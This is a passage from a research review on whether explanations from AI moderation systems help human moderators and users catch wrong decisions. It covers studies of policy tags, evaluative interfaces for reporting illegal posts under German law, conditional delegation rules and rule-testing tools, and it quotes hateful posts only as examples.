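The AI's decision was wrong only for the harmless posts. For the violations with wrong explanations, a moderator who notices the bad reason might reject the correct decision. One such post called Muslim countries "full of terrorists", but the edited tags listed the writer's trans boyfriend as the target.

One harmless post in the PLEAD dataset reads, "Women like me are scum? Shut up". PLEAD tags "Shut up" as negative stance because the writer is rejecting the insult. The researchers deleted that tag and left the others, so moderators saw correct tags for a target and a dehumanising comparison, but nothing marking the two words that made the flag wrong. A rule trace would have contained a false statement that a moderator could dispute, whereas with tags the error appears only as a missing tag.

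For other harmless posts, the researchers invented tags instead, such as one for a reference to a protected group that the post did not contain. A moderator could see this kind of error on the screen. Calabrese and colleagues do not report separate results for the two kinds of error, so it is unknown whether visible errors were easier to catch.

Neither the policy rule nor the tags changed moderators' accuracy significantly, either overall or on the two groups of posts with simulated errors. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because someone who marked every post as a violation would have scored 90%, while individual moderators who saw only the post scored between 73.1% and 92.1%.

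For the posts with simulated errors, the appendix plots each moderator's accuracy but gives no averages. The sample size shows roughly how large a change the experiment could have missed. Each moderator judged 80 harmless posts in each setting, which makes 2,000 judgements per setting. If p is the share of correct judgements, an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

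2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/2,000).

That is 3.5 percentage points if moderators are right 80% of the time and 4.4 if they are right half the time. The same calculation applies to the violations with wrong explanations. The true figure is higher if the explanations affected some moderators or posts much more than others.

A large effect on error detection is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Suppose that without tags, moderators wrongly confirm 20% of mistaken flags. If tags raised this to 23%, moderators would confirm 15% more mistaken flags, but the experiment would probably have missed the change. It could also have missed an improvement of the same size.

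The instructions may have weakened any effect. Calabrese and colleagues told the moderators to judge the post, not whether the explanation was correct, and told them they were being timed on each decision. This is a sensible way to measure speed, but it gave moderators no reason to check the explanation for signs that the flag was wrong. Some noticed wrong tags anyway and complained about them in the survey. Moderators also said they still needed to read the whole post for context.

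The experiment judged moderators' decisions against crowdsourced labels that the researchers had adapted to Snapchat's policy. Platforms usually treat professional moderators' decisions as correct, so some decisions recorded as mistakes may have followed the policy more closely than the labels did. The experiment also included no harmful posts that the system had wrongly cleared. Every screen, even in the setting without explanations, began with a notice that someone had reported the post as potentially harmful.

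The Snapchat moderators may have resisted the kind of persuasion that Wang and colleagues observed because of their expertise, or because they saw a different type of explanation. Calabrese and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' raters were crowdworkers, and that non-professionals often change their minds about a post even when they receive no new information. But those raters also read free-text rationales, which give reasons for a conclusion, while the moderators saw tags that only label a few words. No experiment here gave both types of explanation to both groups.

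Even the expert Snapchat moderators said that slang, unfamiliar words and symbols, and missing cultural context make them unsure in their usual work. Neither a policy rule nor a tag explains what a slang word means. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free-text rationales for difficult posts. A correct rationale could supply the missing knowledge, but GPT-3.5's account of the Alabama joke shows the risk of a wrong one.

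### Authors who want to appeal

None of these experiments tested people whose posts had been removed, so they do not show whether naming the broken rule helps people contest wrongful removals in particular. Holland (2025) proposes an experiment with players of online games, but it would measure how different explanations affect the perceived fairness of automated moderation. Fairness ratings would not answer the question, since people may consider a correct removal unfair because they dislike the rule, or accept a wrongful one because the notice sounds official.

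An explanation improves appeals if it raises the share of them that contest wrong removals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and authors appeal 30% of both the wrong and the correct removals. The figures below are invented to show two possible effects of naming the rule behind each removal.

| | Appeals against wrongful removals | Appeals against correct removals | Share of appeals that are justified |
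|---|---|---|---|
| No rule named | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| Rule helps authors judge their case | 45 | 180 | 20% |
| Rule encourages everyone to appeal | 45 | 405 | 10% |

In both of the last two cases, authors contest 50% more wrongful removals. Wrongful removals make up a larger share of the appeals moderators review only in the first case. In the second, moderators have 450 appeals to read instead of 300, and the extra work may make them less careful with each one.

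The Snapchat result is a poor guide to which of these would happen, because the moderators already knew the rules, while many authors have never read the policy. Authors also know what they meant, so the person who wrote about the uncle would immediately recognise "quotes the comparison to condemn it: no" as the mistake and could say so in an appeal. But someone who had posted the insult sincerely would learn from the same line which excuse to give.

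## Whether to justify one answer or argue several

Most of the explanations in these experiments supported a single conclusion, so anyone who doubted it had to think of alternatives on their own. Wang and colleagues also showed people short arguments for both labels side by side, but their ratings hardly changed. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a similar principle for decision aids, called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against several answers instead of recommending and defending one. An evaluative interface displays this evidence without preselecting an answer.

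*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) gives the main reason for arguing several answers instead of justifying one. Recommendations leave people little control over a decision, so they may distrust the system altogether or rely on it too much. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also draws on cognitive science to argue that people naturally decide by comparing competing hypotheses, so a decision aid should supply material for the comparison.

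### Evidence in place of a recommendation

One way to produce such evidence is to calculate its weight. In the standard definition, the weight of a piece of evidence for a hypothesis is

log [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)].

The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if it is less likely. Suppose the phrase "should be ashamed" appears in 20% of posts that quote an insult to condemn it, but in only 2% of posts that mean the insult. The ratio is 10, so the phrase has a weight of 1 (the base-10 logarithm of 10) for the hypothesis that the writer condemns the insult. If the odds were nine to one against that hypothesis before, the phrase makes them ten to nine in favour.

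In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a display based on such weights. People who used it decided more accurately and relied less on the system than people who saw either a recommendation or an explanation alone. They also rejected correct answers slightly more often than people who saw a recommendation.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found no such gain in accuracy. Its 290 participants performed equally well with both designs, but those who saw recommendations accepted weaker evidence as sufficient, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Overall accuracy may not show such a change. Suppose two moderators each judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless posts. If one gets 20 of each wrong, and the other misses 10 harmful posts but removes 30 harmless ones, both are right 80% of the time. Experts were as susceptible to the shift as novices,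 so a platform can't assume that its professional moderators would avoid it.

Evaluative interfaces also take more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* advises using them where the stakes justify that effort and people have time to explore the options, and Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale. Evaluative interfaces are therefore probably unsuitable for most routine moderation. Appeals, quarantines of whole communities and legal complaints are better candidates.

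### One provision in two displays

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on legal complaints in a paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users who report illegal content should give adequate reasons. In Germany, Facebook's form for such reports offers 22 legal categories and "Something else", and few users know how they differ.

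One post in the experiment called foreigners parasites and demanded that they be driven out. The correct category is § 130, incitement to hatred, the same provision that von Cossel turned into a tree. Suppose the AI wrongly favours § 111, public incitement to crime. The conventional display highlights § 111 and adds a short justification, such as "The post urges readers to drive people out." The evaluative display highlights nothing and lets the user inspect arguments like these (the wording is invented):

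| Provision | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| § 111, public incitement to crime | Urges readers to drive people out | Names no particular crime |
| § 130, incitement to hatred | Calls foreigners parasites | Could be a crude demand for stricter immigration laws |
| § 166, defamation of religions | Attacks a group of people | Mentions no religion |

When the AI was wrong, the researchers slanted the experiment's evaluative display by giving the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments and playing down its competitors. Users still saw that there were other provisions to consider.

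A rule trace could show only the tree for the provision the software chose, or it could show where the trees for all three provisions succeeded or failed. Presenting the conditions as arguments, though, would hide which ones are necessary. In von Cossel's example of the post about "German potatoes", two required elements were present and one was absent. A list of arguments would make this look like two to one in favour of a violation, but the missing element means the post did not violate the provision. An evaluative display of rules would have to mark the necessary conditions.

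The evaluative approach is clearly attractive for the post about the uncle who called migrants vermin, because a program that must also argue for keeping the post has to look for something in its favour, and "He should be ashamed" is the obvious candidate. But the program would have to read the post again. If it only rephrased its leaf judgements, it would start from "quotes the comparison to condemn it: no" and have no argument for keeping the post.

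### Reporting illegal posts in an experiment

Sekwenz and colleagues recruited people in Germany through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. They kept 450, with 150 in each of three groups:

- no AI help
- one suggested provision with a short justification
- arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected

Everyone saw the same list of provisions and a feed of twelve posts. Ten posts were harmless, and the other two were illegal variants of one case. Depending on the participant, the case involved a banned symbol, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred or illegal drug sales. The researchers based the cases on German court decisions and used ChatGPT to turn them into posts.

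To report a post, participants chose a provision, marked the legal elements the post met and the words that met them, and recommended an action such as a warning or removal. They earned £1.60, plus up to £2.00 for choosing correctly and giving good reasons.

Each person with AI help received correct output for one illegal post and wrong output for the other, in an order that varied between participants. The wrong output was one of three types. For a post that incites hatred under § 130, examples are:

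- **Near-miss:** a closely related provision, such as § 111 on incitement to crime
- **Overbroad:** a related provision that stretches the law too far, such as § 166 on defaming religions
- **Out-of-scope:** an irrelevant provision, such as § 201a on private images

### What people did with wrong output

When the system's output was wrong, 74.0% of people using the evaluative interface chose the correct provision, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single justified suggestion. Adjusting for legal knowledge, familiarity with AI and trust in automation made little difference to the result.

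The gap depended heavily on the type of error. The paper's odds ratios and group sizes give a rough estimate of accuracy for each type.

| Type of wrong output | Single justified suggestion | Evaluative interface |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | about 23% | about 76% |
| Overbroad | about 45% | about 78% |
| Out-of-scope | about 75% | about 70% |
| All (reported) | 46.0% | 74.0% |

These estimates do not account for differences between the four legal cases, but they imply 112 correct answers in the evaluative group, close to the actual 111.

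Near-miss errors did by far the most harm. With a single suggestion, fewer than one person in four recovered from them. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. Most people can see at once that a law on private images has nothing to do with insulting foreigners. But to reject § 111, they have to compare it with § 130, and only the evaluative interface showed them arguments about both.

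Sekwenz and colleagues write that the evaluative interface had an advantage for all three types of error, but their odds ratios imply little or no advantage for out-of-scope errors. Their second measure, which scores how far the chosen provision was from the correct one, also suggests little or no advantage for these errors. The five-point deficit in the table could easily be chance, since each group had only about 50 people with this type of error.

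They also report that the evaluative interface raised the odds of a correct choice about elevenfold, a figure that applies to near-miss errors. Across all three error types, the odds were 2.85 to 1 with the evaluative interface and 0.85 to 1 with a suggestion, a ratio of about 3.3.

When the AI was right, the order reversed, with accuracy of 82.0% for the evaluative interface and 86.7% for the suggestion. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), but a separate test also did not show that accuracy with the two displays was within five points. Some loss is plausible, since Le and colleagues also found that people rejected correct answers slightly more often.

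### Whether no help would have been better

The 28-point gap may exist because the evaluative interface helped people find the right provision, or because the justified suggestion led them away from one they would have found alone. The unaided group's accuracy would distinguish these explanations. If it was 45%, the evaluative interface helped greatly and the suggestion did no harm, whereas if it was 75%, the suggestion did severe harm that the evaluative interface only avoided. Sekwenz and colleagues compare the unaided group with the others on the quality of their written reasons, but leave it out of the accuracy results.

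The out-of-scope errors give an indirect indication of how well people would do without AI. People who dismiss an absurd suggestion must rely on their own judgement, and about 75% of those in that position chose correctly. If unaided people did about as well, near-miss suggestions cut accuracy by about 50 percentage points, and the evaluative interface restored it to roughly its level without AI. On the same guess, the justified suggestion would be worse than no help once the AI was wrong in more than about 29% of cases. These estimates rest on one subgroup of 44 people, and an absurd suggestion may have made some of them think harder.

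A study of tutoring decisions supports the more pessimistic reading. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people who saw AI suggestions made more mistakes on the questions the AI got wrong than people who saw none, whether the suggestion was a bare label or came with written reasoning or highlighting. With the label alone, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and people recruited through Prolific on 75.5%. Tutoring differs from moderation, but this study included a group without AI suggestions, which the German experiment lacked.

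### When the extra scrutiny pays

The break-even formula from the start of this report shows when the evaluative interface is worth its losses. It gained 28 points when the AI was wrong and lost 4.7 when the AI was right, so the break-even error rate is

4.7/(28 + 4.7) = 0.14.

On these figures, the evaluative interface gives higher overall accuracy than a justified suggestion when the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. The counts are small, though. With 150 people in each group, 42 more chose correctly with the evaluative interface when the AI was wrong, and seven fewer did when the AI was right.

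Data from seven people are a weak basis for estimating the break-even rate. If all answers are treated as independent, the rough 95% intervals are 17 to 39 points for the gain and −4 to 13 points for the loss. A negative loss means that the evaluative interface was better in both situations. The break-even rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about a third.

The choice also depends on which mistakes the AI makes. The experiment used the three types in roughly equal numbers. If every error were a near-miss, the break-even rate would be about 8%, while for out-of-scope errors the evaluative interface might never be worth using. Real systems probably make more near-misses than absurd errors, which favours the evaluative interface. For example, the models von Cossel prompted often made a near-miss by flagging Holocaust denial under § 130(1), when a neighbouring subsection covers it.

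The low error rate among confident decisions counts against the evaluative interface. If the German results carried over to the confident half of Qwen2.5-32B's decisions, with Hu's error rate of 4.4%, the interface would lower accuracy by about three points. A platform might still accept that loss if it cared more about catching errors. If correcting one wrong output were worth four times as much as keeping a correct one, the break-even error rate would fall to about 4%.

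The evaluative interface probably also takes longer to use. When the AI's output was correct, the median decision took 236 seconds with the evaluative interface and 204 seconds with a suggestion. The evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.064 in one test and 0.0498 in a second, one-sided test), but extra reading should take extra time. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of 1,000 reports and every report takes 32 seconds longer. The evaluative interface would then produce about 19 more correct reports but add nearly nine hours of work, or almost half an hour per additional correct report. A user who files one report may not mind the extra 32 seconds, but they would nearly triple the time per post for the Snapchat moderators, who averaged 18 seconds.

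Sekwenz and colleagues suggest using the evaluative interface selectively, for instance when the model's confidence is low, when it rates several categories as plausible, or when the user's choice conflicts with the AI's. The first two triggers would miss errors the model makes with high confidence. The third could catch them, but only if users chose an answer before seeing the AI's.

### Better choices without better reasons

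Choosing the right provision did not make people better at explaining why it applied. Two trained annotators rated the written reasons from 1 to 5 for coverage of the legal elements, proportionality, depth and overall quality. The largest difference between the three groups was 0.17 points, and none of the differences was significant. The 95% intervals comparing the evaluative interface with the suggestion rule out an improvement of more than about 0.3 points. Sekwenz and colleagues think the evaluative interface helped people revise a choice but not construct an argument. They add that the form already prompted everyone for legal elements and evidence, which may have left less room for improvement.

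A platform could therefore receive a report filed under the correct provision but with reasons no better than before. The moderator would still have to work out the argument supporting the complaint.

The evaluative interface did not lead to milder enforcement either. After an overbroad error, 91.7% of its users recommended a severe action such as removal or suspension, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a suggestion, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Every post in this comparison was illegal, even though Sekwenz and colleagues call the severe recommendations over-removal. Removing a post that calls refugees an infestation is not excessive just because the AI named the wrong law, so the measure is a poor guide to whether people would remove harmless posts.

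### From prepared arguments to rule traces

The experiment is good evidence that how wrong output is presented affects how many people accept it. It is much weaker evidence about rule traces, because the explanations were prepared texts rather than the output of a program that had applied explicit conditions. The errors were also planted, so they were not confident errors in the strict sense.

The evaluative interface removed the preselected answer, added alternatives, included arguments against each one and gave people more to read. Any of these changes could have produced the gain. If removing the preselected answer was responsible, a platform could show an ordinary rule trace and withhold the verdict until the moderator had chosen. But a trace that listed only satisfied conditions would not help if the gain came from the counterarguments, however the platform presented the verdict.

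The amount of detail may also have revealed the right answer. Many of the less relevant provisions had only minimal or placeholder arguments, so users could have guessed that the right answer was among those with fuller ones. Users would not have this clue in a real system with equally good arguments for every provision. If that system covered all 22 categories on Facebook's form, they would also have far more to read.

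Another problem is that the two posts were variants of one case, so half the participants presumably received correct help with one post and then wrong help with a very similar one. Someone who had just learned that "Foreigners are parasites" falls under § 130 could apply the same provision to a post calling refugees an infestation, whatever the AI said. This was possible in both groups, but people who had read arguments about several provisions may have learned more from the first post. Moderators would rarely see a correct explanation of a very similar post just before the AI made a confident error.

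The participants were also lay users choosing among laws they had little reason to know. Professional moderators know their platform's policy, so a list of alternatives may help them less. But Benk and Miller's finding about experts suggests that knowledge alone might not keep them from being swayed by a preselected answer.

Finally, the task involved a different kind of mistake from most of those in this report. Participants had to notice that an illegal post was illegal under another provision, and they saw no AI output on the harmless posts. A moderator who corrected § 111 to § 130 would improve the record but still remove the same post. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts (39 of the 489 recruits were left out for this or for technical problems), so the results can't show whether either display encouraged false reports. In the case of the uncle, the moderator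 has to see that no provision applies. An evaluative interface would help with that only if it included arguments that the post breaks no rule.

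## Whether people find more errors by testing the rules themselves

A moderator who checks decisions one at a time has to find each error separately. Moderators can instead read, write or change the rules and see which posts each change affects. In the LiveEvents demonstration, the repeated word "gang" was easy to notice only because several comments containing it appeared side by side.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1% of a platform's removals contain "gang", and 80% of those are wrong, compared with 5% of all other removals. A moderator who reads 200 removals from the general queue will see about two posts with "gang" and about a dozen wrong removals, so the word is unlikely to stand out. If the moderator instead searches for "gang" and reads 20 removals, about 16 will be wrong, compared with about one at the usual rate. But somebody has to think of searching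 for "gang" first.

### Deciding when to trust a classifier

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested a method in which people decide in advance which posts a classifier may act on. Each rule was a single keyword. If a comment contained the keyword and the classifier labeled it toxic, the system reported it. In the experiment, the system took no action on comments that matched no rule, but a platform could send them to human reviewers.

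The following invented comments show how a rule for the word "you" would work.

| Comment | Toxic? | Contains "you"? | Classifier's label | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are a pathetic liar. | Yes | Yes | Toxic | Yes |
| Nobody wants you here. Get lost. | Yes | Yes | Toxic | Yes |
| I've met doorstops smarter than you. | Yes | Yes | Not toxic | No |
| What a pathetic liar. | Yes | No | Toxic | No |
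| You nearly killed me with that joke! | No | Yes | Toxic | Yes |
| This damn heat is killing me. | No | No | Toxic | No |
| Thank you for fixing the table. | No | Yes | Not toxic | No |

The classifier alone would report five comments, three of them correctly, for a precision of 60%. A plain filter for "you" would do equally well. The delegation rule requires both conditions, so it reports three comments, two of them correctly (67%). But it catches only two of the four toxic comments, while the classifier and the filter each catch three.

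The rule prevents the wrong report about the heat even though no one noticed the error. It does nothing about the joke, because that comment falls in the region where the moderator has chosen to trust the classifier.

The keyword "you" was one of the most successful rules on the Wikipedia comments in the experiment. The classifier was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

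### What 240 crowdworkers achieved

Lai and colleagues recruited 240 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, which resembled the classifier's training data. The other half worked with Reddit comments, on which the classifier's F1 score fell from about 0.8 to 0.6. Many of its errors on Reddit were confident, and 42% of its flags were wrong even with a threshold of 0.93 for the probability of toxicity.

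For each source of comments, the researchers divided people among four conditions:

- the classifier's predictions
- predictions with local explanations, which highlighted the words behind each "toxic" prediction
- predictions, local explanations and a global explanation, which listed the 15 words the classifier relied on most often
- no classifier, so that each keyword reported every comment containing it

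Participants could search for a word, read the comments that contained it and add it to their rules. They had to submit at least ten rules. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost the same amount for every 100 harmless ones.

With both sources, delegation rules were more precise than the classifier alone (p < 0.001). On Wikipedia, they were also more precise than keyword rules without the classifier (p < 0.001). On Reddit, they were not, partly because a few insults indicated toxicity so reliably that reporting every comment containing them worked very well.

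These results show that untrained people can find regions where a classifier is more reliable, even without labelled data, but not that delegation catches more harmful comments. Lai and colleagues compared the rules with the classifier working alone, but only on precision, and about ten keywords will leave many toxic comments uncovered. The researchers accept this because volunteer moderators have limited time, but it might not suit a platform where missed violations matter more.

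### Faster rules, but not better ones

Explanations did not make the rules significantly more precise with either source. But people who saw the global list wrote more rules per minute than people who saw only predictions (p = 0.031), largely because they took words from the list.

On Reddit, this shortcut reduced precision. Only six of the 15 listed words gave better precision than the classifier alone. Taken together, the rules of people who saw the list were less precise than those of people who saw only predictions (p = 0.028) or had no classifier (p = 0.004).

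Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose common but imprecise words such as "fuck". That word can't explain the difference from the predictions-only group, since 58.6% of people in each group chose it. "Idiot" is a better candidate because it was on the list, was less precise than the classifier alone, and was among the ten most popular rules only for people who had seen the list.

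This is a version of the sceptics' worry about persuasion. The list accurately described which words the classifier used, but some people seem to have treated it as advice about which words to trust. They could have searched for each word and read the results, but the explanation may have made that check seem unnecessary.

### Finding the faulty part of a rule

Many volunteer moderators already write explicit rules. On Reddit, a program called AutoModerator applies them, and in 2021 it accounted for 58.9% of the content moderators removed. In *ModSandbox*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed five Reddit moderators who used it. The moderators had no good way to test a rule before it affected real posts. Wrongful removals were especially hard to find, because they saw them only if the post's author complained or they searched the log themselves. Even though the rules were explicit,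 two moderators also had trouble working out which part of a rule had caught a post.

ModSandbox lets moderators try a rule on existing posts without affecting the community. It also ranks the posts on which the rule has probably made a mistake:

1. The moderator collects a few examples of posts that the rule should catch.
2. A language model converts every post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
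3. The program averages the lists for the examples and measures how similar each post is to that average.
4. Among the posts the rule caught, the least similar come first as possible false positives. Among the posts it did not catch, the most similar come first as possible false negatives.

In one illustration, the two most likely false positives had similarities of 0.152 and 0.162, and the two most likely false negatives had similarities of 0.565 and 0.558. The ranking depends heavily on the examples, so a harmful post that resembles none of them will be near the bottom of the list of possible false negatives, where a moderator may never look.

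ModSandbox also shows which part of a rule is responsible. An AutoModerator rule contains one or more checks, and a post must pass all of them. Each check is a list of words, any one of which is enough. For example:

body contains ("stress" OR "working space" OR "work") AND title contains ("work" OR "company" OR "job")

Bars beside each rule, check and word show how many posts it catches, and how many of those the moderator wants to catch or leave alone. In this example, the bars show that "work" in the title catches many unwanted posts. The program also highlights the word in each post, and pointing at it shows the part of the rule it triggered.

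That highlight is a simple rule trace, but a keyword rule assigns no probability to its decisions, so its mistakes are not confident errors. It also has no leaf judgements to dispute, because the post either contains "work" or does not. People can only question whether the word should affect the decision.

### Twenty moderators test ModSandbox

Song and colleagues tested the program with 20 moderators and 595 posts from a Reddit community about computing careers. One task was to write rules to catch questions about getting a computing job without a relevant degree, and the other was to write rules to catch posts related to Covid-19. The researchers chose these topics to avoid exposing people to abuse.

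All the moderators first wrote the best rules they could with a basic search tool. Ten then revised their rules with ModSandbox, while the other ten, the control group, had a second attempt with the basic tool. This comparison matters because a second attempt alone might improve the rules, but six of the ten in the control group left their rules unchanged in both tasks.

ModSandbox users made larger changes to their rules than the control group did. In the careers task, the average number of words or phrases in their rules rose from 10.6 to 16.8, while the control group's average rose from 8.5 to 9.6. One moderator's first rules caught 552 of the 595 posts, and the revised rules caught 108.

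The main numerical result is the extent to which the moderators' rules caught the same posts, measured with Fleiss' kappa. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Control: first attempt | Control: second attempt | ModSandbox group: basic tool | ModSandbox group: ModSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.156 |
| Covid-19 | 0.773 | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.732 |

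Agreement between moderators rose with ModSandbox in both tasks, but it remained low in the careers task. In the Covid-19 task, the ModSandbox group's final agreement was lower than the control group's agreement on its first attempt. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because moderators may all make the same mistake.

The researchers also measured success by whether the posts caught by the revised rules were more similar to the examples. In the careers task, this similarity rose for eight of the ten ModSandbox users, though the average change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). But the researchers calculated similarity with the same method that ModSandbox uses to rank posts, so excluding the posts at the top of the false-positive list would tend to raise the score, whether or not those posts were mistakes.

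A direct test would have compared the rules with correct labels. Two annotators labelled the posts, but they disagreed too often for Song and colleagues to use their labels for this. The researchers could still use the labels to test the ranking, which moved relevant posts towards the top in the careers task but helped much less in the Covid-19 task. Posts about the pandemic covered many subjects, so their overall meaning was a poor guide to whether they belonged together.

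The study shows that moderators used the program to find problems and rewrite their rules, but it doesn't show how many errors they removed. It also can't separate the effect of the highlighted traces from that of the ranking, because the ModSandbox group had both.

### Labels, rules or prompts

Keyword rules are only one way to tell software what to remove. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2025), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared three. (This is a different team from the one that tested GPT-3's explanations of tweets.) They asked 37 people without programming experience to build personal filters for YouTube comments on videos about gun control. Each person built one filter by each method:

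- labelling comments to train a classifier
- writing rules from lists of words and phrases
- describing unwanted comments in prompts to GPT-4

People first labelled 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" according to their own preferences. They then had 15 minutes for each filter, and the researchers scored the filters against those labels. The table shows the differences between the final filters in percentage points, with statistically significant ones in bold.

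| | Rules compared with labelling | Prompts compared with labelling | Prompts compared with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Precision | **+9.7** | +7.4 | −2.3 |
| Recall | −2.7 | **+20.5** | **+23.2** |
| F1 | +3.6 | **+14.1** | **+10.5** |

Prompts had the best F1 score because they found many more unwanted comments. On average, people wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments. With recall 23.2 points higher, prompts caught about eight more of those than rules did. Since accuracy was about the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that people wanted to keep. Someone who considers a wrongful removal worse than a missed comment might reasonably prefer the rules.

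The easiest method to start with depended on what people wanted. Labelling suited people who recognised unwanted comments when they saw them but couldn't describe them. Prompts suited people with clear, general preferences, such as removing calls for violence, while rules worked best for specific topics or events. Prompts gave the fastest start overall, reaching 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average.

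None of the methods made mistakes easy to correct. With labelling, people could not tell which of their labels had caused a mistake. With rules, they could see which phrase had caused a comment to be removed, but often had no good way to fix the mistake, because the same phrase could be hostile in one comment and harmless in another. Prompts could in principle express such distinctions, but people struggled to word them. One participant could not explain why a prompt against harmful descriptions had removed "Jessica is the best". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still let it through.

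Precision levelled off or fell with both rules and prompts. Wang and colleagues observed that people tended to add new categories of unwanted comments rather than narrow their existing ones, because narrowing took more thought. People may therefore notice an error without fixing its cause.

The GPT-4 model dates from November 2023, and a current model would probably follow subtle instructions better. Platforms can now test their own policy wording with models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, by changing a clause and rerunning the model on the same posts. But new wording can change the label of any post, while removing a keyword can affect only posts that contain it, so whoever rewrites a clause has to check a much wider range of posts for new errors.

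### Correcting a model with one general rule

When the fault lies inside a neural network, rewriting the platform's policy may not help. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, tried to correct such a fault with a general instruction. Their image model first lists the objects in a picture with their shape, size, material and colour, and a second neural network then uses this list to classify the picture. The model's explanations show which properties of which objects influenced the second network. Although the researchers call the model neuro-symbolic, these explanations are not rule traces, because the model has no explicit rules that compute the answer.

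One class consisted of pictures with a large cube and a large cylinder. In every training picture of this class, the large cube was grey, so the model could learn to look for grey instead of the right shapes. In the test pictures, the cube could be any colour. Accuracy across all three classes was 98.6% on pictures that kept the misleading colour and similar patterns, but 81.7% on the test pictures. For the class with the large cube, it was 53.0%.

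The correction was a single rule, that grey should never influence a decision. The researchers trained the model with a penalty for explanations that gave importance to grey:

total loss = classification error + penalty for relying on grey

Accuracy on the class with the cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy across all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Each class had the same number of test pictures, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Results varied considerably between training runs, but the averages suggest that the rule improved accuracy on one class largely at the expense of the others. Giving the model the full correct rule for each class raised overall accuracy more, to 91.3%.

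A moderation team might likewise instruct a classifier to ignore the word "gang". The classifier could then stop flagging the harmless comments but miss threats in which the word matters, so the team would need to test the change on all kinds of posts.

Stammer and colleagues simulated the user's feedback. They knew what to correct because they had built the grey cubes into the data. Their experiment shows that a general rule can change what a model relies on, but no person had to discover the problem from an explanation.

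### What this means for a single removal

These four studies concern faults that affect many posts, such as a badly chosen keyword or a kind of comment that a classifier handles poorly. No participants were asked to use an explanation to judge whether a single decision was wrong, so the results can't show whether a rule trace would lead a moderator to notice that the post about the uncle who called migrants vermin was wrongly removed.

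They do suggest another use for the trace. Because it records each leaf judgement separately, a platform could collect every removal with the line "quotes the comparison to condemn it: no". At 18 seconds per post, the average for Snapchat's moderators, one person could read 400 of these in about two hours. If several posts ended with "He should be ashamed" or "This is disgusting", that would point to a fault in that leaf judgement, even if each had looked like an isolated mistake.

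This approach works only for errors that recur. If the system removes a joke between two friends because it lacks the history of their conversation, there may be no similar posts to compare it with. People whose posts are removed also can't see other people's removals, so they have to check the decision on its own.
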